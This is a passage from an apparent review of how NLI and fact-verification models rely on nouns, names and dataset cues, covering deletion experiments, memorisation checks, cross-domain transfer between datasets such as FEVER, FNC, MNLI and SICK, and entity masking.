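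Raw accuracy is hard to compare across datasets, because a drop of 15 points means more when a model starts closer to chance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report retained performance, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) ÷ (accuracy on intact text − chance)

RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns:

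R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) ÷ (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72%

Prompted models need a further correction, because damaged text can bias them towards one answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each label's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then choosing the label with the highest result.

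Suppose a model scores one pair 2.0 for neutral, 1.8 for contradiction and 0.5 for entailment, so it would answer neutral. If the average scores are 2.5, 1.0 and 0.9, subtracting them leaves −0.5, 0.8 and −0.4, and the answer becomes contradiction. This correction does not use the true labels. It raised DeepSeek's retained performance on MNLI without nouns from 22% to 49%.

The table gives accuracy on intact text and retained performance, both in percent. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

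| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, retained without nouns | MNLI, retained without verbs | ANLI, intact | ANLI, retained without nouns | ANLI, retained without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 81 | 56.1 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 74 | 75.2 | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 79 | 61.6 | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 76 | 51.4 | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 66 | 55.6 | 25 | 56 |
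| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71 | 71.4 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 64 | 57.7 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 50 | 63.6 | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 60 | 77.9 | 38 | 68 |

The systems that answer directly, without first reasoning step by step, retained 36% to 72% on MNLI without nouns but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The 36% may be misleading because it comes from Mistral Large 3, which gave no label scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not correct its answers. The next lowest MNLI figure among these systems is 47%.

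Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models had the same training data and retained nearly the same share on MNLI, although one has more than four times as many parameters.

Deleting nouns may do more damage on ANLI than on MNLI partly because it removes more text. The 2021 study counted about 28 nouns in an average pair from ANLI's first round and about eight in one from MNLI. Nouns are also a larger share of ANLI's words. But this can't be the whole explanation, because verbs are a smaller share of the words in ANLI than in MNLI, and deleting them still did more damage on ANLI for every system that answers directly.

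Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception, retaining nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). It may be able to reconstruct some of what is missing, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because they tested only one reasoning model, on 400 items per task, without the correction for answer bias. Sampling error alone could move its MNLI figure by about 13 points in either direction.

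### Had the models memorised MNLI?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a language model may have seen its test pairs during pretraining and recognise them even without their nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen got it right for 29% of MNLI items and 27% to 34% of ANLI items.
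- They measured how probable OLMo 3 32B found the least likely words in each item, since familiar text should contain fewer surprises. The first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar.
- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier version, for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 21% of MNLI's premises, but 72% and 71% of those in ANLI's first two rounds. Long hypotheses turned up only 1% to 4% of the time in either dataset.

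The models had probably been trained on many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI, but there is little sign that they had been trained on its premise-hypothesis pairs. If familiarity with the source text made models more robust to missing words, they should have been more robust on ANLI than on the other dataset.

They also compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items, across four models, four datasets and five kinds of alteration. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance.

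These checks cannot rule out memorisation, because the search finds only exact copies and the other models' training data are not public. RoBERTa's result is some evidence against memorisation, since RoBERTa learned the task from MNLI's training pairs and it too keeps most of its MNLI performance.

Alternatively, the hypotheses may contain cues that survive the deletion. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the items by whether a simple hypothesis-only classifier labelled them correctly. When nouns were removed from MNLI, the open models lost less accuracy on the items the classifier got right than on the others. The difference was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen. But the hosted models didn't show this advantage, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on those items than on the others. The evidence for hypothesis cues on MNLI is therefore mixed.

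### New pairs that no model had seen

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and used two other language models to write most of the hypotheses. Of the pairs, 168 were written using MNLI's instructions and examples, and 148 were written under instructions to avoid the best-known hypothesis cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and only pairs where they agreed with the intended label were kept.

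The two styles differed as planned. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI style and 41.9% on the cue-free style.

The table shows the percentage of performance retained. In the last two columns, only the nouns and verbs remain, so words such as "not", "no" and "never" are removed.

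| Model | Without nouns, MNLI style | Without nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
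| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free pairs. Reliance on cues in the function words explains both results. Memorisation can't explain them, because the pairs were new.

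The size of the effect is less certain. DeepSeek's gap without nouns is only 4 points, and the models aren't independent tests because they were all given the same pairs. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most pairs had only one volunteer's label.

Hypothesis cues also explain only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Qwen retained 72% on the new MNLI-style pairs, 47% on the new cue-free pairs and 29% on ANLI, so it was still much more robust on the cue-free pairs than on ANLI. DeepSeek retained 53%, 49% and 25%, so cues leave nearly all of its gap unexplained. ANLI's long, noun-heavy premises may account for some of the remaining difference.

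A model can be robust to missing words without relying on cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested five of the models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, and found no useful cues in its yes/no questions. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with all the evidence removed, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

### Why attention and deletion seem to disagree

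The attention counts suggest that nouns are very important to the models, but on MNLI the models keep much of their performance without them. These results are compatible because high attention to nouns does not show that the label depends on them. A model may compare the nouns in two texts closely and still choose the label because the hypothesis contains "never".

Testing adverbs makes the role of negation clearer, since English taggers normally class "not" and "never" as adverbs. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis left only nouns and verbs in MNLI, the four models they ran themselves retained 30% to 38%. Keeping the adverbs too raised this to between 49% and 59%. On ANLI the same change added at most 5 points. However, adverbs are rarer in most of ANLI, and a "not" can also be legitimate evidence, so shortcuts don't explain all of the difference.

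A small drop in performance without nouns doesn't prove that a model ignores them when they are present. If the nouns and a negation point to the same label, the model can still answer correctly from the negation alone. On ANLI, which has fewer other cues, the models that answer directly lose most of their above-chance performance without the nouns.

Deleting a noun also can't show which cue a model was using, because it removes the noun's link to a label, its match in the other text and its meaning all at once. Swapping a name in both texts, as in the Singapore Airlines example, would at least keep the match. The 2021 study found no clear relation between word overlap and accuracy across its altered test sets, but it compared averages for whole sets, which could hide a relation among individual pairs. The deletion studies don't cover FEVER or FNC, where the attention counts come from, so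 names could matter more there than nouns do in MNLI.

A model can use a cue and still be able to infer. On the cue-free pairs with all their words intact, the eight language models scored between 93% and 98%, not far below their 98% to 100% on the MNLI-style pairs. These pairs were fairly easy, and the instructions targeted only cues in the hypothesis, so word overlap may still have helped. But the models evidently didn't need a negation word in the hypothesis to recognise a contradiction.

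## How much do models lose in a new domain, and why?

A model that has learned cues specific to one dataset should do worse on another, and it nearly always does. But besides their vocabulary, two datasets usually differ in their labels, the length of their texts and how people made the pairs. A fall in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the model relied on such cues, until we account for the other differences.

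### Three ways a cue can fail

A cue based on a specific noun fails when that noun is absent from the new text or goes with a different label, as Donald Trump's name did on Weibo in 2018. Word overlap fails when its relationship to entailment changes.

That link can change even if people write exactly as before. Let p be the share of pairs that are entailments, a the share of entailments with full overlap, and b the share of other pairs with full overlap. Among the pairs it applies to, the overlap rule is right this often:

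precision = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In MNLI's training set, p is about 1/3, a is about 1.65% and b is about 0.10%, which gives the familiar 89%:

(0.333 × 1.65) ÷ (0.333 × 1.65 + 0.667 × 0.10) ≈ 0.89

Now suppose that a new collection has the same a and b, but that only 5.7% of its pairs are entailments:

(0.057 × 1.65) ÷ (0.057 × 1.65 + 0.943 × 0.10) ≈ 0.50

The rule is now right only half the time, although the entailments and the other pairs look the same as before. A share of 5.7% is plausible, since only 7.4% of FNC pairs are labelled "agree". With equally common labels, the rule would also be right only half the time if full overlap became about eight times as common among the non-entailments, for example because writers made false statements by swapping names. Neither change would affect a model that judged pairs by what the texts mean.

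The first two kinds of failure can occur without any change of domain. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took contradictions from SNLI's training data that depend on a pair of opposites, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words. The result is still a contradiction, but the two words may never have appeared in that order in training. The table groups Decomposable Attention's predictions by the label that the swapped pair had most often in training.

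| Usual label of the word pair in training | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 551 | 543 (98.5%) |
| Neutral | 26 | 21 (81%) |
| None, because the pair never occurred in this order | 40 | 20 (50%) |

Here an absent cue lowered accuracy more than a misleading one, though both groups are small. ESIM got 60% of the 40 unseen pairs right, and a simpler recurrent network got 40%. The models had seen each of these pairs in reverse order, so they had evidently not learned that if one word is the opposite of another, the second is also the opposite of the first.

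Unseen pairs did not lower accuracy in this way when one word was broader than the other, as with "footbridge" and "bridge". Decomposable Attention scored 77.7% on unseen pairs of this type, against 69.1% on all swapped pairs of this type. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that the pretrained word vectors already contain information about which word is broader. If so, an unfamiliar word is a problem mainly when the model has no other source for the missing information.

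### FEVER and FNC

The best-known drops in score come from the Arizona group that produced the attention counts, which trained models on FEVER or FNC and tested them on both. The table gives scores in percent for models trained on ordinary, unmasked text. The Decomposable Attention figures come from Suntwal and colleagues, and Panenghat and colleagues reprint them. The first BERT figures come from Mithun and colleagues, and those for the last three models come from their second 2021 paper, on student models that learn together.

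| Model | Training set | Tested on FEVER | Tested on FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | FEVER | 83.43 | 48.86 |
| Decomposable Attention | FNC | 41.16 | 68.99 |
| BERT | FEVER | 94.15 | 68.93 |
| BERT | FNC | 73.21 | 96.39 |
| Mini BERT | FEVER | 83.86 | 69.50 |
| Mini BERT | FNC | 54.11 | 89.33 |
| BERT, second paper, cased | FEVER | 90.88 | 66.68 |
| BERT, second paper, cased | FNC | 73.78 | 99.21 |
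| BERT, second paper, uncased | FEVER | 91.95 | 64.21 |
| BERT, second paper, uncased | FNC | 76.59 | 99.45 |

The cased BERT models in the two papers appear to be the same, but their scores differ by up to 3 points even after averaging over three runs. Small differences in this table therefore mean little.

All four papers measure the drop by comparing a model's test score in its training domain with its score in a new domain. Decomposable Attention loses 34.6 points going from FEVER to FNC and 27.8 going the other way, and the first BERT loses 25.2 and 23.2. But these drops compare scores on two different tests, and one test may be harder. Comparing two models on the same test avoids this problem. On FNC, the Decomposable Attention model trained on FEVER scores 20.1 points below the one trained on FNC. On FEVER, the model trained on FNC scores 42.3 points below the one trained on FEVER.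 Going from FEVER to FNC therefore produces the larger drop but the smaller gap between models.

### What a constant answer would score

Of the 75,385 FNC pairs, 54,894 (72.8%) are unrelated. *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (2017) reports 18,349 unrelated pairs out of 25,413 (72.2%) in the test set. A program that always answered "unrelated" would therefore have a test accuracy of 72.2%, higher than every FEVER-trained model in the table and even the Decomposable Attention model trained on FNC itself.

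There is a complication, because the Decomposable Attention figures may not be plain accuracies. Suntwal and colleagues call them that, but they also describe the improvement from masking as a gain in "FNC score", the challenge's official measure. This gives a quarter of a point for telling related pairs from unrelated ones, and another three quarters for the right label on a related pair. On this measure, always answering "unrelated" earns only 39.4%, as Hanselowski and colleagues report. Always answering "discuss" earns more:

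(4,464 × 1 + 2,600 × 0.25) ÷ (7,064 × 1 + 18,349 × 0.25) ≈ 43.9%

Of the 7,064 related pairs, 2,600 have a label other than "discuss". The model's 48.86% is 5 points better than always answering "discuss" if it is an FNC score, but 23 points worse than always answering "unrelated" if it is an accuracy. Suntwal and colleagues describe the out-of-domain performance as "marginally above chance".

High scores on FNC need similar care. The system in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* labelled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly, but only 6.6% of those where the article disagrees with the headline. BERT's 99% on this test set is hard to believe because it would allow at most about 200 errors among the 7,064 related pairs, and the five people who labelled a sample for Hanselowski and colleagues agreed only weakly about which related label applied (a kappa of 0.22, where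 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

One possible explanation is that the 99% comes from pairs held out of the training part, which cover the same news stories as the pairs used for training. The official test part has 100 new topics. Hanselowski and colleagues found that their own system's F1 score, averaged over the four labels, was about 0.2 lower on the official test than on held-out pairs, and they regard the official test as out-of-domain. If BERT's in-domain score depends on familiar stories, it makes the loss in a new domain look larger than it is.

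The FEVER test set also differed between studies. Suntwal and colleagues used the 19,998 claims of the shared task's development set, which has 6,666 claims for each label according to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018), so a constant answer scores 33.3%. Both 2021 papers instead tested on 26,252 claims drawn at random from the training part, where always answering "supports" would score about 55%. Decomposable Attention's 41.16% is therefore 8 points above a constant answer, Mini BERT's 54.11% is about 1 point below one, and the first BERT is 18 points above one.

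The second paper nevertheless reports Decomposable Attention's scores in the same table as its own models' scores. Its test claims also share Wikipedia pages with its training claims, which probably raises the scores of models trained on FEVER.

### Labels that do not match

Suntwal and colleagues had to convert FEVER's three labels into FNC's four to test a FEVER model on FNC. They split the "not enough information" claims into two groups, labeling a claim "discuss" if its evidence came from the closest Wikipedia page and "unrelated" if its evidence was a random sentence.

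The second half of this rule works fairly well because FNC's unrelated pairs are also random matches, but the first half doesn't. An FNC article labelled "discuss" reports a story without taking a side. In one example from Hanselowski and colleagues, the headline says Israel opened dams and flooded Gaza, and the article gives both the Palestinian officials' account and Israel's denial. A sentence from a neighbouring Wikipedia page, by contrast, is merely uninformative. The converted FEVER data contain hardly any examples of what "discuss" means in FNC, so even a careful person who learned the labels from those data would get many "discuss" pairs wrong.

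The labels also have very different frequencies, shown here in percent.

| Label | FEVER training data, converted | FNC test part |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 55.0 | 7.5 |
| Disagree | 20.5 | 2.7 |
| Discuss | 4.1 | 17.6 |
| Unrelated | 20.4 | 72.2 |

An unsure model tends to choose a label that was common in training. Here that label is "agree", which is correct for one in thirteen FNC pairs.

The choice of evidence for unverifiable claims affects accuracy even within FEVER. Thorne and colleagues found that Decomposable Attention scored 80.82% when these claims were paired with a sentence from the nearest page, and 88.00% when they were paired with a random sentence. A version trained only on SNLI scored 38.54%, about 5 points above chance.

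### Longer evidence

FNC articles have 372 words on average. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) count about 36 words in FEVER's evidence when it consists of selected sentences (*Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*). Decomposable Attention adds up one comparison for every evidence word, so its sum has about ten times as many terms for an FNC article as it usually had in training. Mithun and colleagues' first BERT took in at most 128 word pieces, including the headline, so it never processed most of an average article. A long article is also likely to contain more of a headline's words by chance, which makes overlap a weaker sign of agreement.

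Results from Thorne and colleagues give an idea of how much evidence length matters. When they gave Decomposable Attention whole FEVER documents instead of the selected sentences, accuracy fell from 80.82% to 63.68% for the version trained with nearest-page sentences, and from 88.00% to 69.05% for the version trained with random ones. Longer evidence lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points with no change of domain, about half of the drop from FEVER to FNC. The documents averaged 369 words in Pan and colleagues' version of FEVER, almost exactly the length of an FNC article.

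We can't subtract this from the 34.6 points, because the effects of length, labels and vocabulary may overlap. But little of the FEVER–FNC drop is clearly due to names and nouns. Masking the names, which should remove the noun identity cue, recovered about 5 of the 35 points. None of these studies changed the vocabulary while keeping the labels, test-set balance and evidence length fixed.

### A cue that survives the move

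Hanselowski and colleagues ran a cleaner cross-domain test. They built a second dataset, ARC, from readers' posts in *New York Times* debates on questions such as whether same-sex colleges are outdated. ARC has the same format and four labels as FNC, and its unrelated pairs were also matched at random. The table gives F1 scores for their recurrent network, which also uses hand-made features such as word counts.

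| Label | Trained and tested on FNC | Trained on FNC, tested on ARC | Trained and tested on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.910 | 0.935 |
| Discuss | 0.757 | 0.182 | 0.194 |
| Agree | 0.501 | 0.321 | 0.451 |
| Disagree | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.518 |

The network remained very good at spotting unrelated pairs. Hanselowski and colleagues examined the errors of the challenge's three top systems and found that the systems relied mostly on shared words. Low overlap is a sign of a random match in both datasets, so the word-overlap shortcut probably transferred best.

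The "discuss" row shows a sharp drop, but a network trained on ARC did hardly better. Hanselowski and colleagues explain that readers' posts often don't refer explicitly to the claim, which makes the label hard for any model to predict. The FNC network falls short mainly in telling agreement from disagreement. It scored 0.33 lower than the ARC-trained network on "disagree", a label that covers only 2% of FNC pairs but 10% of ARC pairs.

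### When only the subject changes

MNLI comes closer to varying only the subject matter. Its matched test pairs come from the five genres in the training data, and its mismatched pairs come from five others. Panenghat and colleagues found no loss on the mismatched pairs. Decomposable Attention scored 60.95% on the matched pairs and 61.43% on the mismatched ones, and ESIM scored 68.84% and 69.40%.

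The new genres must contain many unfamiliar names, so models that depended heavily on particular names should have lost some accuracy. More likely, the models kept using cues from the crowd workers' writing habits, since crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier did about equally well on both sets, which supports this explanation.

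But models still lose accuracy when they move between SNLI and MNLI, even though the workers who wrote the two datasets had nearly the same instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one or both of these datasets and tested them on the other and on a third, SICK. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models. KIM is a version of ESIM with added knowledge from WordNet, and ELMo is an early pretrained language model.

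| Training set → test set | ESIM | KIM | ESIM with ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 66.4 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| MNLI → MNLI | 76.8 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 59.2 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI → SICK | 54.3 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| MNLI → SICK | 47.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 55.0 |

The average drop across all six models was 24.9 points. BERT lost only 3.6 points when trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, compared with 14.9 in the other direction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude from this that training on several genres helps.

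This conclusion depends on comparing each model's score on the new dataset with its score on the dataset it was trained on. SNLI is an easier test, so a model trained on MNLI seems to lose little when tested on it. Compared with a BERT trained on the target dataset, BERT trained on MNLI scored 10.0 points lower on SNLI, and BERT trained on SNLI scored 8.5 points lower on MNLI. For ESIM, the gaps were 21.6 and 17.6 points. By this measure, training on MNLI, which covers more genres, had no advantage. BERT's kind of pretraining did help, roughly halving the loss. KIM's extra knowledge of word relations, which had made it the most robust model on Breaking NLI, made little difference here.

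SICK is the most informative case because its subject matter is close to SNLI's. Its sentences come from descriptions of photographs and videos, but its pairs were assembled automatically, without crowd workers writing hypotheses to fit a given label. Every model trained on SNLI lost more than 31 points on SICK.

Some of this loss comes from SNLI and SICK using different definitions of contradiction. One SICK pair describes a young child running over fallen leaves and a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT answered "contradiction", which would be right in SNLI, where both sentences describe the same photograph. The SICK label is neutral because the sentences could describe two different children. Adding MNLI to the training data barely helped, as we would expect if the definitions differ.

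The errors also don't look much like those the overlap rule would produce. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list five randomly chosen mistakes that BERT made when trained on SNLI and tested on SICK. None is a false entailment, although the sentences in most of these pairs share several words. Their older recurrent encoder did make such errors. For example, it accepted that two dogs are "running quickly" through a park when the premise has them "walking slowly". These samples are very small, but they are a reason not to assume that overlap is why a model fails in a new domain.

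In these comparisons, the loss depends more on how people made and labelled the pairs than on what the pairs are about. Medical text fits this pattern reasonably well. When Panenghat and colleagues trained Decomposable Attention on MNLI and tested it on MedNLI, it scored 51.47%, about 9.5 points below its score on MNLI. The drop is modest given how little vocabulary the two datasets share, and MedNLI's clinicians wrote a hypothesis for each label, as MNLI's annotators did. But this model had less accuracy to lose than most, because it scored only about 61% on MNLI, where others have got 72% with the same architecture. We also can't tell how hard the MedNLI test is, because there is no version of the model trained on MedNLI to compare with.

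### Encoders and language models on other fact-checking data

Pan and colleagues made the broadest comparison in fact verification. They trained RoBERTa on each of 11 datasets and tested it on the others. In three-label classification, the best model trained on another dataset scored on average 20.8% lower than the model trained on the target dataset.

Much of the loss came from claims labeled "not enough information". A model trained on FEVER with selected sentences as evidence had an F1 score of 89.28 out of 100 on that version, but only 55.57 on the same claims with whole passages as evidence. When Pan and colleagues removed the "not enough information" claims from training and testing, the score on whole passages rose to 89.08. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same change raised the FEVER model's score from 56.15 to 87.37. Random guessing also scores higher with two labels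 than with three, but only by about 17 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty distinguishing refuted claims from those the evidence leaves open.

The amount of training data also matters. When the model was trained on 800 FEVER examples instead of about 145,000, its score on SciFact fell to 19.64. This is another reason to be cautious about comparing FEVER with FNC, since the Arizona group trained on 119,197 FEVER claims but only 40,904 FNC pairs.

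Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, traced one such failure to a cue in the training data. One encoder and three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on SciFact, had F1 scores, averaged over the labels, of 86 to 88 out of 100 on SciFact, but only 31 to 44 on HealthVer, a set of claims from health questions. In the version of SciFact that Kumar used, every claim labeled "not enough information" has an empty evidence field. The models had learned to check whether there was any evidence, and they identified this label perfectly on SciFact. In HealthVer, such claims come with relevant but inconclusive evidence, so this cue is absent.

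The scores for each label support this. On HealthVer, Mistral-7B trained on SciFact scored 60.1 on "supports", 52.9 on "refutes" and 20.1 on "not enough information". Trained on the same number of HealthVer examples, it scored 71.1, 61.7 and 62.7. About two thirds of the gap between the two versions therefore comes from the "not enough information" label, and from a cue unrelated to words.

Kumar also argues, less convincingly, that a change of domain cannot be the explanation because models trained on HealthVer transferred well to SciFact. HealthVer is harder for any model, including GPT-4o, which scored 85.6 on SciFact and 53.2 on HealthVer without training on either. Mistral lost about as much in each direction, scoring 20.8 points lower on HealthVer and 19.1 lower on SciFact than versions trained on the target dataset. The empty evidence fields also inflate the SciFact score in that comparison,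 but they don't show that the change of subject did not lower performance.

Some recent models lose very little. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, describes a test in which RoBERTa's F1 score fell by about 2% on text from another subdomain. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) introduces INLI, a dataset about what a text implies without stating it, built from four sources. A model trained on three of them did better on the fourth than GPT-4 or Claude 3 when prompted with examples from all four. But like MNLI's genres, the four sources are parts of one dataset, so all four may reflect the habits of the people who built it.

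Accuracy in a new domain also doesn't show whether a model uses the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests this by removing the evidence in several rounds. A model that depends on the evidence should stop reaching the original verdict once the relevant part is gone. With the paper's training method, which is based on FEVER, models stopped at once on FEVER and after about two rounds on SciFact and two sets of claims about climate and Covid-19. The other methods it compared tended to improve either accuracy or reliance on evidence while reducing the other.

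The drop in a model's score on one new dataset is a poor guide to the drop on another. Boglioni and colleagues also ran their two-label experiment, where guessing gives 50%, with SNLI as the training set. OPT, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on SNLI, 76.8% on science questions and 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. OLMo 2, with 32 billion, scored 98.0%, 60.7% and 69.6% on the same datasets. OPT generalised better than OLMo 2 to the science questions but did no better than guessing on PAWS.

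Boglioni and colleagues tested whether accuracy on different test sets rises and falls together. They measured accuracy repeatedly during training, subtracted what the SNLI or MNLI score would predict, and correlated the remainders across seven other datasets. Two test sets that rose together in one model could move in opposite directions in another. This suggests that reliance on overlap was not the main thing that varied during training, because the test sets that penalise it should then have improved together in every model.

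## Does hiding names and nouns improve transfer?

Masking replaces names with tags and leaves the labels and most of the text unchanged, so researchers can run the same transfer test with and without names. This isolates the effect of names better than comparing two datasets, which differ in many other ways. If relying on specific nouns hurts transfer, hiding the names should raise the model's score in the new domain.

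The Arizona group had already tried a model that hardly used specific words. In *A mostly unlexicalized model for recognizing textual entailment*, Paul, Sharp and Surdeanu (2018) worried that a system trained on news might learn that sentences like "Palestinians recognize Texas as part of Mexico" tend to be unsupported, which would not help in a scientific domain. Their model relied on features such as the proportion of negated verbs, antonyms and noun overlap, so they were already trying to drop noun identity while keeping word overlap. They attributed its poor performance on FEVER to a borrowed retrieval system and an unfinished set of features.

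### Four ways to hide a name

Suntwal and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find names, dates and numbers, and compared four ways of hiding them.

- Deletion removes them.
- Plain tags replace each one with its class, such as "organization".
- Numbered tags also mark repeats. The first organisation in the claim becomes "organization-c1" and keeps that tag wherever it recurs. A name that occurs only in the evidence gets an "e" instead of a "c".
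- Numbered tags with word senses extend this to other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, using coarse WordNet classes such as "motion" and "act".

The table shows the claim about Singapore Airlines and the end of its evidence under each scheme. The last two columns give the word overlap for the whole pair, first as it stands and then if the evidence named Turkish Airlines instead.

| Scheme | Claim | End of the evidence | Overlap | Overlap, wrong airline |
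|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service | entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines | 8/9 | 7/9 |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service | entered commercial service on with | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Plain tags | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service | entered commercial service on date with organization | 6/7 | 6/7 |
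| Numbered tags | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service | entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1 | 6/7 | 5/7 |
| Numbered tags with senses | With organization-c1, the artifact-c1 motion-c1 commercial act-c1 | motion-c1 commercial act-c1 on date-e4 date-e5 date-e6 with organization-c1 | 6/7 | 5/7 |

Deleting names or replacing them with plain tags hides which company each text names and whether both name the same one, so the pair looks the same whether or not the evidence is about the right airline. Numbered tags hide the names but preserve the overlap between the texts, at least where the tagger works. In this example, the tagger recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so that match is lost.

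### What masking did to Decomposable Attention

The table gives the scores that Suntwal and colleagues report, in percent.

| Masking | FEVER → FEVER | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 48.86 | 68.99 | 41.16 |
| Deletion | 75.34 | 40.23 | 66.45 | 33.33 |
| Plain tags | 76.23 | 46.27 | 69.40 | 35.72 |
| Numbered tags | 82.31 | 53.59 | 65.85 | 46.47 |
| Numbered tags with senses | 75.26 | 46.71 | 45.51 | 51.77 |

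Numbered tags improved transfer between FEVER and FNC by about 5 points in each direction. Deletion and plain tags hide the original words just as well, but both lowered transfer. Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking approaches improved cross-domain accuracy, but their figures show no improvement for plain tags in either direction, or for word senses from FEVER to FNC.

Deletion did worst. With deletion, the model trained on FNC scored 33.33% on FEVER, exactly what it would score by giving every claim the same label, so it probably did that. The label was likely "not enough information", which covers 91% of FNC after the conversion to three labels.

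In the FEVER → FEVER column, replacing names with plain tags lowered the score by 7.2 points, and numbering the tags recovered 6.1 of them. This suggests that names helped the model mainly by showing whether the two texts mentioned the same entity. Knowing which entity a name referred to added at most about a point, although FEVER's split by Wikipedia page left little opportunity for this to help.

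The largest gain, from 41.16% to 51.77% with word senses, is the hardest to interpret. The same scheme cut accuracy within FNC by 23 points, so the model trained on FNC scored higher on FEVER than on FNC itself. Suntwal and colleagues suggest that the length of FNC's evidence is partly responsible. Label balance may matter too, because a model that favours FNC's majority label does well on FNC and badly on FEVER's balanced test set. Weakening this tendency will lower the FNC score and raise the FEVER score, even if the model gets no better at inference. Scores for each label would settle this, but the paper reports only overall scores.

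### Did the gain come from hiding identity?

Numbered tags preserve overlap and also make it easier to detect. In ordinary text, "Singapore" has the same vector whether or not the claim mentions it, so the model has to compare the texts to find the match. After masking, a "c" in an evidence tag means the name also occurs in the claim, and an "e" means it doesn't. A model could learn to recognise unrelated articles just from the absence of "c" tags.

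Masking also helps with rare names. Decomposable Attention gives many of them the same random vector, which can create false matches. Suntwal and colleagues gave each numbered tag its own vector by adding a little random noise to the vector for the class word, such as "person". The 5-point gain may therefore come from weaker identity cues, clearer matches, or both. The failure of plain tags suggests that clearer matches contributed a good deal.

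The size of the gain is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study by Suntwal and colleagues reports scores for models trained on FEVER and tested on FNC of 40.45% without masking, 29.91% with deletion, 39.59% with plain tags and 52.60% with numbered tags. The schemes rank in the same order in both versions, but numbered tags gained 12 points over no masking in the earlier version and 5 in the later one. The estimates differ mostly because the unmasked score changed by more than 8 points between versions, while the score with numbered tags changed by only 1.

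### Medical text and the limits of the tagger

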